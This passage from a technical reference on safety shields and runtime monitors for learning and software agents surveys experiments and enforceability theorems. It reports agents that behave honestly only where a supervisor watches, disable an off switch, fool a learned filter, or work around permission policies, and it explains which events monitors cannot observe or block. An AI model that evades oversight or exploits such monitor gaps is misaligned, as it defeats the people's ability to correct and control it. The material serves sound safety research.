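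The experiments compared this design with shields built from simple estimates in two variants of each of three environments: media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level, even though the agents earned high rewards. The cautious shields met it everywhere, but their agents earned lower rewards when data was scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the experiments could not have detected a small shortfall in safety.

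This protection extends to new strategies because the researchers used a simulator to sample every action in every state. Records of an agent's past behaviour would give wide probability ranges for states the agent seldom visited, and a cautious shield would then tend to block new strategies that visited them. Blocking is safer than trusting an estimate of zero, but it also prevents the agent from collecting the missing data. Even a large sample cannot rule out an outcome that has not yet occurred, so the method needs either a list of the possible outcomes or an assumed minimum probability for each.

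### Traps beyond the look-ahead

Some environments are too large for the full computation even when engineers can simulate them perfectly. The Atari 2600 games console has 128 bytes of memory, which allows up to 2<sup>1024</sup> states. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a shield that looks a few steps ahead during play instead of computing the winning region. Before each move, the shield uses the game emulator to search for sequences of *H* actions that break no rule. It then plays whichever action the agent ranks highest among those that begin such a sequence. If there is none, it allows the agent's original choice.

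This breaks the induction. An action that is safe for the next five steps can lead to a state from which only four safe steps remain, and so on until there are none. An agent that never comes near such states will seem safe behind the shield, but a new strategy may lead it into one.

The researchers wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games and checked seven trained agents on each rule from 30 starting positions. Every agent broke 24 of the rules, and only four rules held for all of them. In Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and every agent let the gun overheat when it could have prevented this just by not firing.

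The team then added a shield with a five-step look-ahead to two agents, trained with the algorithms DQN and IQN. Both agents now obeyed all the rules the team had classed as "shallow", meaning that a violation always results from a mistake in the last ten frames. But with or without the shield, the DQN agent had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 rules, and the IQN agent had none for 21. In Bowling, the agent makes a bad throw hundreds of frames before the ball misses every pin. A longer look-ahead quickly becomes impractical, because 18 possible actions give almost 1.9 million sequences of five steps, and each further step multiplies that number by 18. The shield avoids most of this work by following the agent's own plan first and searching for alternatives only if that plan breaks a rule.

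Later systems look further ahead by replacing the exact simulator with a learned one. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) train a neural network to predict how a game will continue and use it to simulate possible futures. They add a safety critic, which estimates the safety penalties that would come after each simulation ends. In their example, a robot stands beside a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. If the robot looks only two squares ahead, it steps onto the belt because the acid is further away, but the critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a critic has an advantage over longer simulations because prediction errors accumulate with every simulated step, and the critic looks further ahead without adding steps.

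In preliminary experiments on a small set of Atari games, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield sharply reduced the rate of violations. They also calculate how many simulated futures the shield needs to estimate a risk to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 738 simulations. However, it assumes that the simulations follow the true rules of the game, and the researchers left the effect of prediction errors to future work. A strategy that takes the game into unfamiliar situations is likely to make those errors worse.

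### How a learner responds when its actions are changed

Some new strategies arise because the agent adapts to the shield itself. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with an extension of the standard model of reinforcement learning. They add a function P<sub>A</sub>(a | π, s), the probability that action *a* is carried out in state *s* when the agent's strategy is π. Without any interference this equals π(a | s). For a shield that removes forbidden actions and rescales the rest, it is

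P<sub>A</sub>(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s, π) if *a* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where Z(s, π) is the total probability that π gives to allowed actions. Suppose the strategy for the small tank at level 3 is to play +1 with probability 60%, 0 with 30% and −1 with 10%. The shield forbids +1, so the agent actually plays 0 with probability 75% and −1 with 25%. P<sub>A</sub> can depend on the whole strategy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave elsewhere.

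Whether an agent adapts to such changes depends on its learning algorithm. Three of the four algorithms in the study keep a score for each action in each state, and update the executed action's score using the reward it brought and the value of the next state. Q-learning values the next state by its highest-scoring action, even if the shield would block that action. "Virtual Sarsa" uses an action drawn from the agent's own strategy before any modification. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the strategy that would be best without interference, so they ignore the shield. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually executed in the next state. It ignores interference with the current action but accounts for future interference, so it learns to seek states with less interference. In some environments it has no stable solution. The fourth algorithm, evolution strategies, tries variants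 of the whole strategy and favours those that earn more reward, so it adapts to the shield in any way that increases its reward.

The convergence proofs assume that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A shield that always blocks an action prevents this. The agent then never learns what the blocked action is worth, and may keep proposing or avoiding it based on its initial guess.

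Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a small task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other one 10% of the time. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit the flaw, for 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent is in reality, a supervisor checks whether it would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the work, and the agent gets a reward of −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended with the same strategy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

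| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality would average a reward of 1.8. Agents trained with evolution strategies earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was watching. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their repeated attempts make the flaw obvious.

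The successful trick would not work against a shield with an absolute guarantee, because such a shield checks the action the agent proposes in its real state, while the supervisor inferred the agent's real behaviour from a simulation. Filters that learn from examples are more vulnerable. Langlois and Everitt mention a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

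Two further tests used small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press it, using only ordinary moves that the agent had from the start. An agent could disable a shield in the same way if it could reach the shield's power supply or software, unless the shield's rule forbids such tampering and its model includes it.

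In the other grid world, the agent passes a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. The results were reversed here: agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because those algorithms ignore its effect on the agent's actions, and agents trained with the other two avoided it. No algorithm produced good behaviour in both worlds, but designers can still get it from Q-learning if they treat the whisky's effect as part of the environment, by recording the move the agent intended instead of the one it made, and continue to treat the supervisor's interruptions as changes to the agent's actions.

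## What happens when an agent gains an action the shield does not know?

A new basic action has no entry in the shield's table. Engineers can block it everywhere (default deny), allow it everywhere (default allow), or classify it by predicting its effects and permitting it only where those effects are safe.

All three responses can be written as the shield's usual test, that an action must keep the system in the winning region W:

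Post(s, a) ⊆ W

Post(s, a) is the set of states that might follow action *a* in state *s* after the environment's next move. Default deny amounts to assuming that an unknown action could lead to any state, including a bad one, while default allow amounts to assuming that it leads only to safe states. Classification uses an estimate between these extremes, and it preserves the guarantee if the estimate includes every state that could actually follow.

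### A stronger pump

The small tank, with levels 0 to 4 and an inflow of 0 or 1, illustrates the difference. (The tank calculations in this section are original to this reference.) Suppose the agent gains a stronger pump that makes the action +2 available.

Under default allow, the tank overflows the first time the agent uses the pump at level 3, because 3 + 2 = 5. Under default deny, the tank stays safe and the agent works as it did before. If engineers know what the pump does, they can add it to the table. From level 2, the pump raises the tank to 4, and the next inflow may cause an overflow. From level 1, it raises the tank to 3, which the next inflow can raise to 4 at most. The shield therefore permits the pump only at levels 0 and 1.

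Partial knowledge also helps. If engineers know only that the pump adds between one and three units, the shield must allow for three, so it permits the pump only at level 0.

| Response | Where +2 is allowed | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default deny | Nowhere | The guarantee, if the environment stays the same | Every use of the new action, including safe ones |
| Default allow | Everywhere | Everything the new action can do | The guarantee |
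| Classification | Levels 0 and 1 | The guarantee and the safe uses | The guarantee, if the predicted effects omit a real one |

Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses whether a shield allows or blocks an unknown action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a pre-shield that takes all available actions and removes the unsafe ones. As long as the list of actions is complete, it makes no difference whether the software stores the safe actions or the unsafe ones. If an action is on neither list, a shield that stores the unsafe actions allows it, while one that stores the safe actions blocks it.

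Software agents often run with nearly default-allow permissions. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not its current task needs them. Providers recommend enabling tools only as needed, which leaves users to apply default deny by hand.

### New moves for the agent and for the environment

Now suppose the environment can add up to 2 units. The winning region is then empty, as it was when the tank faced surges, and the stronger pump doesn't help. But if the agent also gains a larger drain, with the action −2, it can lower the tank from level 4 to 2, and the worst inflow only returns it to 4. The drain also works at every lower level, so the winning region is 0 to 4 again.

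| Agent's actions | Environment can add | Winning region |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, +1 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 4 |
| −1, 0, +1, +2 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 4 |
| −1, 0, +1, +2 | 0, 1 or 2 | Empty |
| −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 to 4 |

This pattern holds for every safety game. Write W(A, E) for the winning region when the agent has the set of actions A and the environment has the set of moves E. If A′ contains all of A and possibly more, and E′ contains all of E and possibly more, then

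W(A, E) ⊆ W(A′, E) and W(A, E′) ⊆ W(A, E)

A new agent action with known effects never shrinks the winning region, and a new environment move never enlarges it. The proof follows the algorithm round by round. A state survives a round if *some* agent action is safe against *every* environment move. An extra agent action therefore adds another way for a state to survive, while an extra environment move adds a condition that every agent action must meet. The calculations with and without the addition start from the same set of states, so the same containment between their surviving states holds after every round.

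The shield's old table stays correct when the agent gains an action, even if nobody recomputes it, because every action the table permits still leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe. Default deny, which blocks any action not in the table, therefore works no matter how many new actions the agent gains.

But the rule assumes that the old actions keep their effects and that the environment gains no moves. Suppose a second program starts running its own pump, which can add one unit per step. The shield may be able to observe this pump but cannot stop it, so the pump's moves belong to the environment, which can now add up to 2 units per step. The old table still permits action 0 at level 3, so the tank can overflow from there even though the agent has used only listed actions. Default deny could have prevented this if starting the program was itself an unlisted action, but not if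 someone else started the program or the agent used a listed command that runs arbitrary code.

Adding an agent that may help does not enlarge the winning region, because the shield still has to plan for the case where it doesn't help. For example, a second operator who can open an extra drain may leave it closed. A drain that is guaranteed to run at every step would help, but it changes the dynamics rather than adding a new move.

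Engineers can prepare for new actors by including them in the game from the start. In the first drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the guarantee held whatever the second drone did, because the model already contained an opponent. But the shield must then be cautious even while the new actor is absent. In the tank example, planning for an extra pump before the agent has the larger drain leaves no winning region.

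For probabilistic shields, a new action with known effects cannot raise the minimum risk in any state, because the minimum now covers more options. It can still make a shield stricter if the threshold is relative to that minimum, as in the work of Jansen and colleagues. In the tank example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a surge of 2, two steps are left, and the shield allows up to twice the minimum risk. At level 4, the safest action was −1, with a risk of 0.10. Adding −2 lowers the minimum risk to 0, so the shield now blocks −1.

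### What default deny costs

The most direct drawback of default deny is that it makes the shield less permissive. The proof that a shield interferes as little as possible covers only the actions in its model, so a shield that denies a harmless new action no longer has this property. Denying a new action can also make old actions unsafe. With inflows of up to 2, a shield that knows about the larger drain permits the action 0 at level 2, because the agent can drain the tank in the next step. If the shield denies the drain, the action 0 is unsafe at that level, and so is every other known action. Default deny would also withhold a newly acquired emergency brake or backup tool when the agent most needs it.

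Default deny also makes some tasks impossible and others harder. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this for 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy refused all network connections except to 205 listed domains. It also made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights, so the results show the combined effect of these restrictions. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

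The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. Most of the additional failures came from running out of time or giving a wrong answer. The effect varied between agents. Over all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points but its costs rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21%. The researchers also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the policy. The median cost roughly tripled under the policy, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling software from source instead of downloading it.

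Much of this loss can be predicted by checking whether the benchmark's reference solution for each task still works under the policy. For the 50 tasks where it did, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For another 32 tasks, the reference solution failed but the researchers found a permitted alternative, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An organisation could run the same check before deciding which actions to add to its list.

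The workarounds also show that default deny does not control what an agent can achieve by combining permitted actions. An agent that cannot download a program may still obtain it through a series of permitted steps. This is harmless if the rule concerns only the download, but if the rule concerns what the program does, blocking the download achieves little.

A listed action can also do harm if the list contains only names. *Sapien* (2026) compares plain lists of permitted tools with finer rules that also restrict a tool's inputs and take earlier actions into account. The comparison uses 949 attacks from AgentDojo, a test suite in which an attacker tries to take control of an agent through the data it reads. It assumes that a hijacked agent can make any tool call its policy permits. Plain lists blocked 82.7% to 86.8% of the attacks, depending on the model, and the finer rules blocked 93.2%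 to 95.2%. The plain lists failed when the attacker needed only tools that the user's task also needed. The finer rules often left read-only tools unrestricted to avoid blocking legitimate work, so an attacker could still make the agent visit a web address of the attacker's choice.

Even a complete default-deny policy can leak information. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that the component checking an action must receive some of its details, such as the recipient of a payment. Giving the checker another field sends more data across a security boundary, but triggers no alarm because it blocks nothing.

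### Predicting what a new tool does

Classifying a new action avoids many of these drawbacks if someone can establish the action's effects, but the agent can't use the action until then. One measurement may be enough to establish the effects of a pump. For software, the developer's description may be incomplete or false.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how much evidence a classifier needs. They took eight harmless tools and made a malicious variant of each, with the same description and visible function but hidden behaviour such as sending data to an outsider. Logical rules then determined whether to reject each tool, admit it with restrictions or admit it freely. The researchers added evidence in four stages: the description, the tool's requests to the operating system, its effects in a mock environment, and an analysis of its source code.

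| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Plus operating-system requests | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| Plus effects in a mock environment | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 81% |

The 88% overstates the rules' performance, because it counts harmless tools admitted with restrictions as correct. At that stage the rules restricted all eight harmless tools and the two malicious ones they failed to reject. With only 16 tools, one decision changes the score by about six percentage points.

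The last two stages err in different ways. A mock run reveals only the effects that the chosen inputs trigger, so it can miss a branch that activates later. Source analysis also flags code that may never run, and it rejected one harmless administrative tool because the tool's code could start other programs and capture the screen. A shield with an absolute guarantee can tolerate only the second kind of error, because Post(s, a) must include every real outcome but may include some that never happen. Neither method produced such a complete set here, and Ravindran and Deochake do not claim to prove that a tool has no hidden functions.

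Some actions have no fixed meaning for a shield to classify. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that rules for individual tools suit agents whose tools have well-defined meanings, but do not suit many agents that operate a computer, browser or phone. A click at the same screen position might open a menu or delete an account, so the shield would have to predict each click's effect from what is on the screen.

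### Skills made of known steps

A skill that combines listed actions is easier to handle. Suppose the agent stores a skill called "fill", which plays +1 twice. In the original tank, with inflows of 0 or 1, a shield that checks each step permits the first +1 at level 2. The tank is then at 3 or 4, where the table forbids +1, so the shield blocks the second step. The induction proof applies unchanged.

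A shield that checks only the skill's name lacks this protection. If an engineer gives "fill" the same entry as +1, the shield permits it at level 2, and the second step can overflow the tank. The shield also can't detect if the agent later edits the skill to play +1 three times, because the name stays the same.

Engineers can instead compute a proper entry for the whole skill. This entry must assume the worst inflow after both steps, so it permits "fill" only at level 0. Checking each step is less restrictive because, from level 1, it lets the skill finish if the first inflow is 0 and stops it if the first inflow is 1. But the agent may then have to abandon a job halfway. If a half-finished job is harmful, the rule must forbid that state, and the shield will then refuse to start a job it might have to interrupt.

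Checking each step works only if the shield can detect the steps. Davidovich and colleagues placed their limits in the operating system, where every process an agent starts inherits them. The agent therefore cannot get around the limits by wrapping forbidden steps in a script.

The shield must also remember earlier steps when the rule depends on them. Reading a private file may be acceptable, and so may sending a message, but doing one after the other can leak the file. The formula

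G (private_read → G ¬external_send)

forbids any external message after a private file has been read. Its automaton needs one extra state to record that the reading has happened, and in that state the shield blocks the message. Ravindran and Deochake tested rules of this kind on 20 scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. The full rules gave the right decision every time, and performance fell substantially without the rules about combinations and unexpected effects. The researchers designed the rules and the scenarios together, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, not that they cover the combinations a real agent might find.

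### When a listed action changes its effects

An action can also keep its name while its effects change. Under the rule above, this counts as losing one action and gaining another. Losing an action can shrink the winning region, and the old table describes an action that no longer exists. If wear makes the tank's ordinary pump add 2 when the agent plays +1, the table still permits +1 at level 2, and the next inflow can overflow the tank. Default deny does not help, because +1 is on the list. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states formally that the shield's model must account for every transition that can occur in the real environment.

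An early experiment shows what happens when this condition fails. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to cross a ten-by-ten grid of ice with 16 holes. For the first 350 episodes, each action moved the robot one square. Then the ice became slippery, and each action moved the robot two squares. The shield used a small neural network to predict the robot's next square and retrained the network when its predictions were wrong.

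Over 50 trials, the shielded robot never fell into a hole before the change, but it did immediately afterwards, until the network had learned the new movement. Averaged over the tests, the rate of unsafe states was 0.77% without a shield and 0.0156% with one. These averages include the long period when the shield's model was correct, so they understate the danger just after the change.

To fix this, the researchers kept the robot away from holes by a margin equal to the latest prediction error. This reduced the rate to 0.00179%, and 60% of the trials had no unsafe states. But the robot took longer to find a new route. In two trials it never recovered when the ice returned to normal, because the network did not get the data it needed to correct itself.

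The outcome is different if only the agent's learning is out of date and the shield's model is current. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a small grid and then placed obstacles across its route. The shield's model included the obstacles. A plain shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented all collisions, but the agent kept proposing its old route and stayed stuck indefinitely. A shield that also simulated the agent's next moves, including its own corrections to them, found routes around the obstacles that were on average 6% longer than the shortest path.

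More recent methods try to detect changes in an action's effects while the agent is running. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) estimate the current dynamics from the robot's latest movements. They trained simulated robots with gravity, friction, mass and other parameters drawn from the range 0.3 to 1.7, then tested them with more obstacles and with parameter values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5. Their shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true parameter values.

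Their theorem limits the long-run rate of violations to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that a prediction misses by more than the shield's safety margin, and ε̄ accounts for steps at which the shield has no safe action to choose. With δ at 2%, the target in the experiments, the limit is 2% if a safe action always exists. It rises to 11.8% if ε̄ is 0.1, and to a meaningless 100% if ε̄ is 1. The theorem also takes δ as given, and a change unlike anything in the training data could make the predictions much worse.

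A shield's own measure of uncertainty may not reveal such a change. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moves 1.5 times faster than in training when it enters a slippery zone. Existing safety filters let it hit an obstacle. One relied on disagreement among several learned predictors, but these had all been trained on the old dynamics and their predictions still matched. Another checked whether its safety estimates were consistent over time, which missed the errors because they were consistent too.

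Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the car's camera image shows afterwards. Their filter replaces the usual safety estimate V at the predicted state ẑ with the worst value nearby:

V̄(ẑ) = min { V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q<sub>max</sub>) }

The radius *q* grows when recent predictions have been poor, up to a fixed limit q<sub>max</sub>. In the slippery zone, the errors rose sharply, V̄ fell, and the filter steered the car away in time. The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin. With outdated camera images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In a simulated task, however, it left more attempts unfinished than some of its competitors.

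Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee. It needs some evidence of a change before the first fatal step. In the tank with the worn pump, that evidence may not exist, because the first wrong prediction can coincide with the overflow.

Engineers can keep a formal guarantee by allowing in advance for changes in an action's effects. The proof for the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues lets the probabilities of those effects vary from one step to the next, so the guarantee holds as long as they stay within the estimated range. But this range narrows as engineers collect more data about the old effects, which leaves less room for new ones. They could widen it deliberately, but the shield would then have to guard against more possibilities, which can make it more restrictive but never less.

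## Which rules can a monitor enforce when the set of events is open?

The shields described so far depend on a model of the environment. A monitor can enforce some rules without one, by checking whether the next event would break the rule and stepping in if it would. Computer security researchers have worked out which rules this method can enforce. Their theorems assume a fixed set of events, but the proofs show what fails when an agent adds new ones.

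### Monitors that stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that check each step a program is about to take and end the program if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way.

A monitor that can only stop a program has access to a single trace, and only up to the present. Whether a trace breaks the rule must therefore depend on that trace alone. A trace that currently breaks the rule must be rejected even if later events could repair the violation, because the program might stop before they happen. Every violation must also be detectable after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so the monitor can enforce only safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, the monitor can prevent a provider who has taken a customer's money from doing anything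 except deliver the service, but it cannot make the provider deliver it.

If a system satisfies a safety property, it still does with some of its possible traces removed. A monitor can therefore enforce a safety property by enforcing a stricter one, so default deny is safe for these properties. Several monitors can also run side by side and enforce all their properties at once.

Even so, a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose a rule forbids any user from waiting more than ten seconds for a resource. An eleven-second wait clearly violates the rule, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time. If the limit is ten program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by ending the program before the eleventh.

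### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor that can edit the trace can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, model such monitors as "edit automata", which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. The monitor's output must always obey the rule, and a trace that already obeys the rule must pass through unchanged.

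This kind of monitor can treat a series of actions like a database transaction. It reports success to the program after each action, but carries out none of them until the whole series obeys the rule. Suppose every series of requests for credentials must end with a login. If a program makes two requests, the monitor holds both back until the program tries to log in, then releases all three actions. A monitor that could only stop programs would have to end this one at the first request.

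The technique works for "infinite renewal" properties. An infinite trace σ obeys such a rule P exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do:

P(σ) ⇔ { σ′ : σ′ is a finite beginning of σ and P(σ′) } is infinite

This class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every rule in the class if the empty trace obeys it and a computer can check whether any given finite trace does. Edit automata can enforce no rules outside the class, apart from one unusual case.

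Whether a monitor can enforce a rule can depend on what the system contains. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With one resource, the monitor can hold back each opening until the program closes the resource. With two, a program can open A, open B, close A, reopen A, close B, reopen B and continue like this forever. It eventually closes whatever it opens, so the infinite trace obeys the rule. But at least one resource is open at every moment after the start, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions, and it therefore cannot enforce the rule.

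Holding actions back also works only if the program can continue without their real effects. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply. The monitor cannot hold the email until it has checked the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. The same problem affects any agent whose next step depends on a web page or another program's answer.

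Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore classify actions by what the monitor can do about them.

| The monitor can | Example |
|---|---|
| Block the action or insert it | Opening a file |
| Block it but not insert it | Sending an email |
| Insert it but not block it | A delay before the system handles a request |
| Only observe it | The passing of time |

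In Schneider's model the monitor can block every action, and in Ligatti and colleagues' model it can also insert every action. Each new tool an agent gains may fall into any of the four groups, so engineers have to find out both what it does and what the monitor can do about it. Recent work still uses the idea of editing a trace. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) can suppress, delay or insert events, but it is not allowed to insert any while the existing output obeys the rule.

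### Actions the monitor can observe but not stop

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) studies monitors that can block some actions but only observe others. It models a monitor as a procedure that accepts or rejects each next action, given the trace so far. The procedure must accept every only-observable action, because the monitor cannot prevent it. A rule is enforceable if some such procedure lets through exactly the traces that obey the rule.

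"Enforceable Security Policies Revisited" proves that a rule is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions. First, the empty trace must obey the rule. Second, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of one that obeys the rule. Third, every trace that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, and that beginning must end in a controllable action, meaning one the monitor can block. The third condition is stricter than ordinary safety, which doesn't require the last action to be controllable.

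The example has five actions: *tick*, *fail*, *login*, *request* and *deliver*. Each tick marks one unit of time. The monitor can observe all five actions but can block only the last three.

One rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. In the formal version, more than three ticks must separate a failure from the next login. To enforce this, a monitor can set a counter to 4 at each failure and lower it at each tick.

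| Event | Counter afterwards | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| *fail* | 4 | Observes |
| *tick* | 3 | Observes |
| *login* | 3 | Blocks |
| *tick*, *tick*, *tick* | 0 | Observes |
| *login* | 0 | Permits |

Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The trace *request*, *tick*, *tick*, *tick* still obeys it, but one more tick breaks it. The monitor can intervene only when the program attempts a controllable action, and a program that waits attempts none. No monitor of this kind can therefore enforce the rule, although it is a safety property in the ordinary sense. A shield that can act for the agent may do better, because it can replace a drone's decision to wait with a move towards the customer if its model shows that delivery is still possible in time.

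Now suppose the system gains a second login route, such as a remote login through another program. The monitor can observe these outside logins but cannot stop them. (This extension of the example is original to this reference.) If someone logs in from outside after a failure, the monitor has to accept both events because it can prevent neither. The resulting trace breaks the login rule, so no monitor can enforce that rule any longer, even though the counter still works for the old login action.

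As with the second program's pump in the tank example, engineers can prevent this only if the agent must take a controllable action to open the outside route. Blocking that action is stricter than the original rule, because it also rules out traces in which the agent opens the route and waits long enough before using it.

If a rule is written as a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each event, engineers can check enforceability simply by looking for a state in which the rule still holds but could be broken by an event that the monitor can observe but not prevent. When the system gains an event, they have to check that event in every state. Basin and colleagues prove that deciding enforceability is, in general, PSPACE-complete for finite-state automata and for LTL formulas. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule, but all known algorithms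 can need exponential time. If the rule contains numerical deadlines, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete, and the memory can grow exponentially too.

No algorithm can decide, for every context-free rule (one that requires an automaton with a stack), whether a monitor can enforce it. Engineers can still settle particular cases. For example, one context-free rule requires a system to undo its earlier actions in reverse order after a failure. Basin and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce this rule if it can block failures, but not if it can only observe them, because another failure may occur halfway through the undoing.

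### Events that no mechanism can observe

An enforcement mechanism can act before a program runs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two methods that do.

| Mechanism | How it works | A rule it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Static check | Accepts or rejects a program before it runs | The program ends within 100 steps |
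| Monitor | Intervenes just before a violation | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Program rewriting | Changes a program before it runs | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

No static check can exactly enforce the rule against writing to the boot sector, because predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever perform a given action amounts to solving the halting problem. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can wait until the program is about to write and stop it then. Waiting does not work for every rule. Suppose a program promises not to use a resource again, and a service gives the resource to someone else. If the first program then uses it anyway and the monitor cannot revoke its access, the monitor detects the violation too late. Determining in advance whether the program would keep its promise would also have required solving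 the halting problem.

Static checks, monitors and rewriters all work with the same fixed set of observable events. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish between a mechanism that lacks computing power and one that lacks information. If a mechanism lacks computing power, another may succeed in its place. But if the set omits an event on which the rule depends, every mechanism fails. Suppose the boot-sector rule covers writes through the usual disk driver, and an agent installs a driver whose writes produce no observable event. None of the three mechanisms can enforce the rule on those writes unless someone extends the set to include them.

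### How a monitor treats an unlabelled event

Sometimes the monitor detects an event but has no label for it. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, represents each event as the set of elementary statements that are true at that step. An observer may be able to detect only some of these statements. If an event makes only undetectable ones true, the observer records the empty set. A call to a new tool produces the same record if nobody has linked the tool to any of the statements used in the rules.

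How the monitor judges this empty record depends on how the rule's author phrased the rule:

| Rule | Formula | Verdict on the new event |
|---|---|---|
| Never send | G ¬send | Not broken |
| Only read | G read | Broken |

When a new tool's events are unlabelled, the monitor checks its rules against an empty set of labels. The set doesn't contain *send*, so the events satisfy "never send" even if the tool sends files to a stranger, and it doesn't contain *read*, so they violate "only read" even if the tool does nothing but read. Rules that list what is forbidden therefore let unlabelled events through, while rules that list what is permitted reject them, much as default deny rejects unlisted actions.

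The weaker version of the drone's take-off rule, ¬takeoff W clearance, shows that a single formula can lead to both kinds of mistake. If the drone learns to launch from a catapult and nobody labels the launch as *takeoff*, it can leave without permission. If air traffic control starts to give clearance over a new radio channel and nobody labels those messages as *clearance*, the drone stays on the ground.

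Schneider describes this problem for a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the label *send* covers every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If a harmless new tool and a harmful one both produce the record ∅, the monitor has to treat them alike because their traces are identical.

A monitor can sometimes infer a hidden event from its consequences. In one of Bollig's examples, a hidden error always leads to a visible signal two steps later, and nothing else causes that signal. In another system, the signal also follows every error, but with no limit on the delay. In a third, runs with and without the error look the same. The monitor needs a model that already includes the error and its consequences, so it cannot infer an event that nobody anticipated. It also infers the event only after it has happened,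 which is too late to block it.

### Rules that never produce a verdict

Even with complete and correct labels, a monitor may be unable to tell whether a system obeys a rule. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a version of LTL with three verdicts, and checked their proofs by computer. For a formula φ and a finite trace *u*, the verdict is

- true, if every infinite continuation of *u* obeys φ
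- false, if no infinite continuation of *u* obeys φ
- "?", in all other cases

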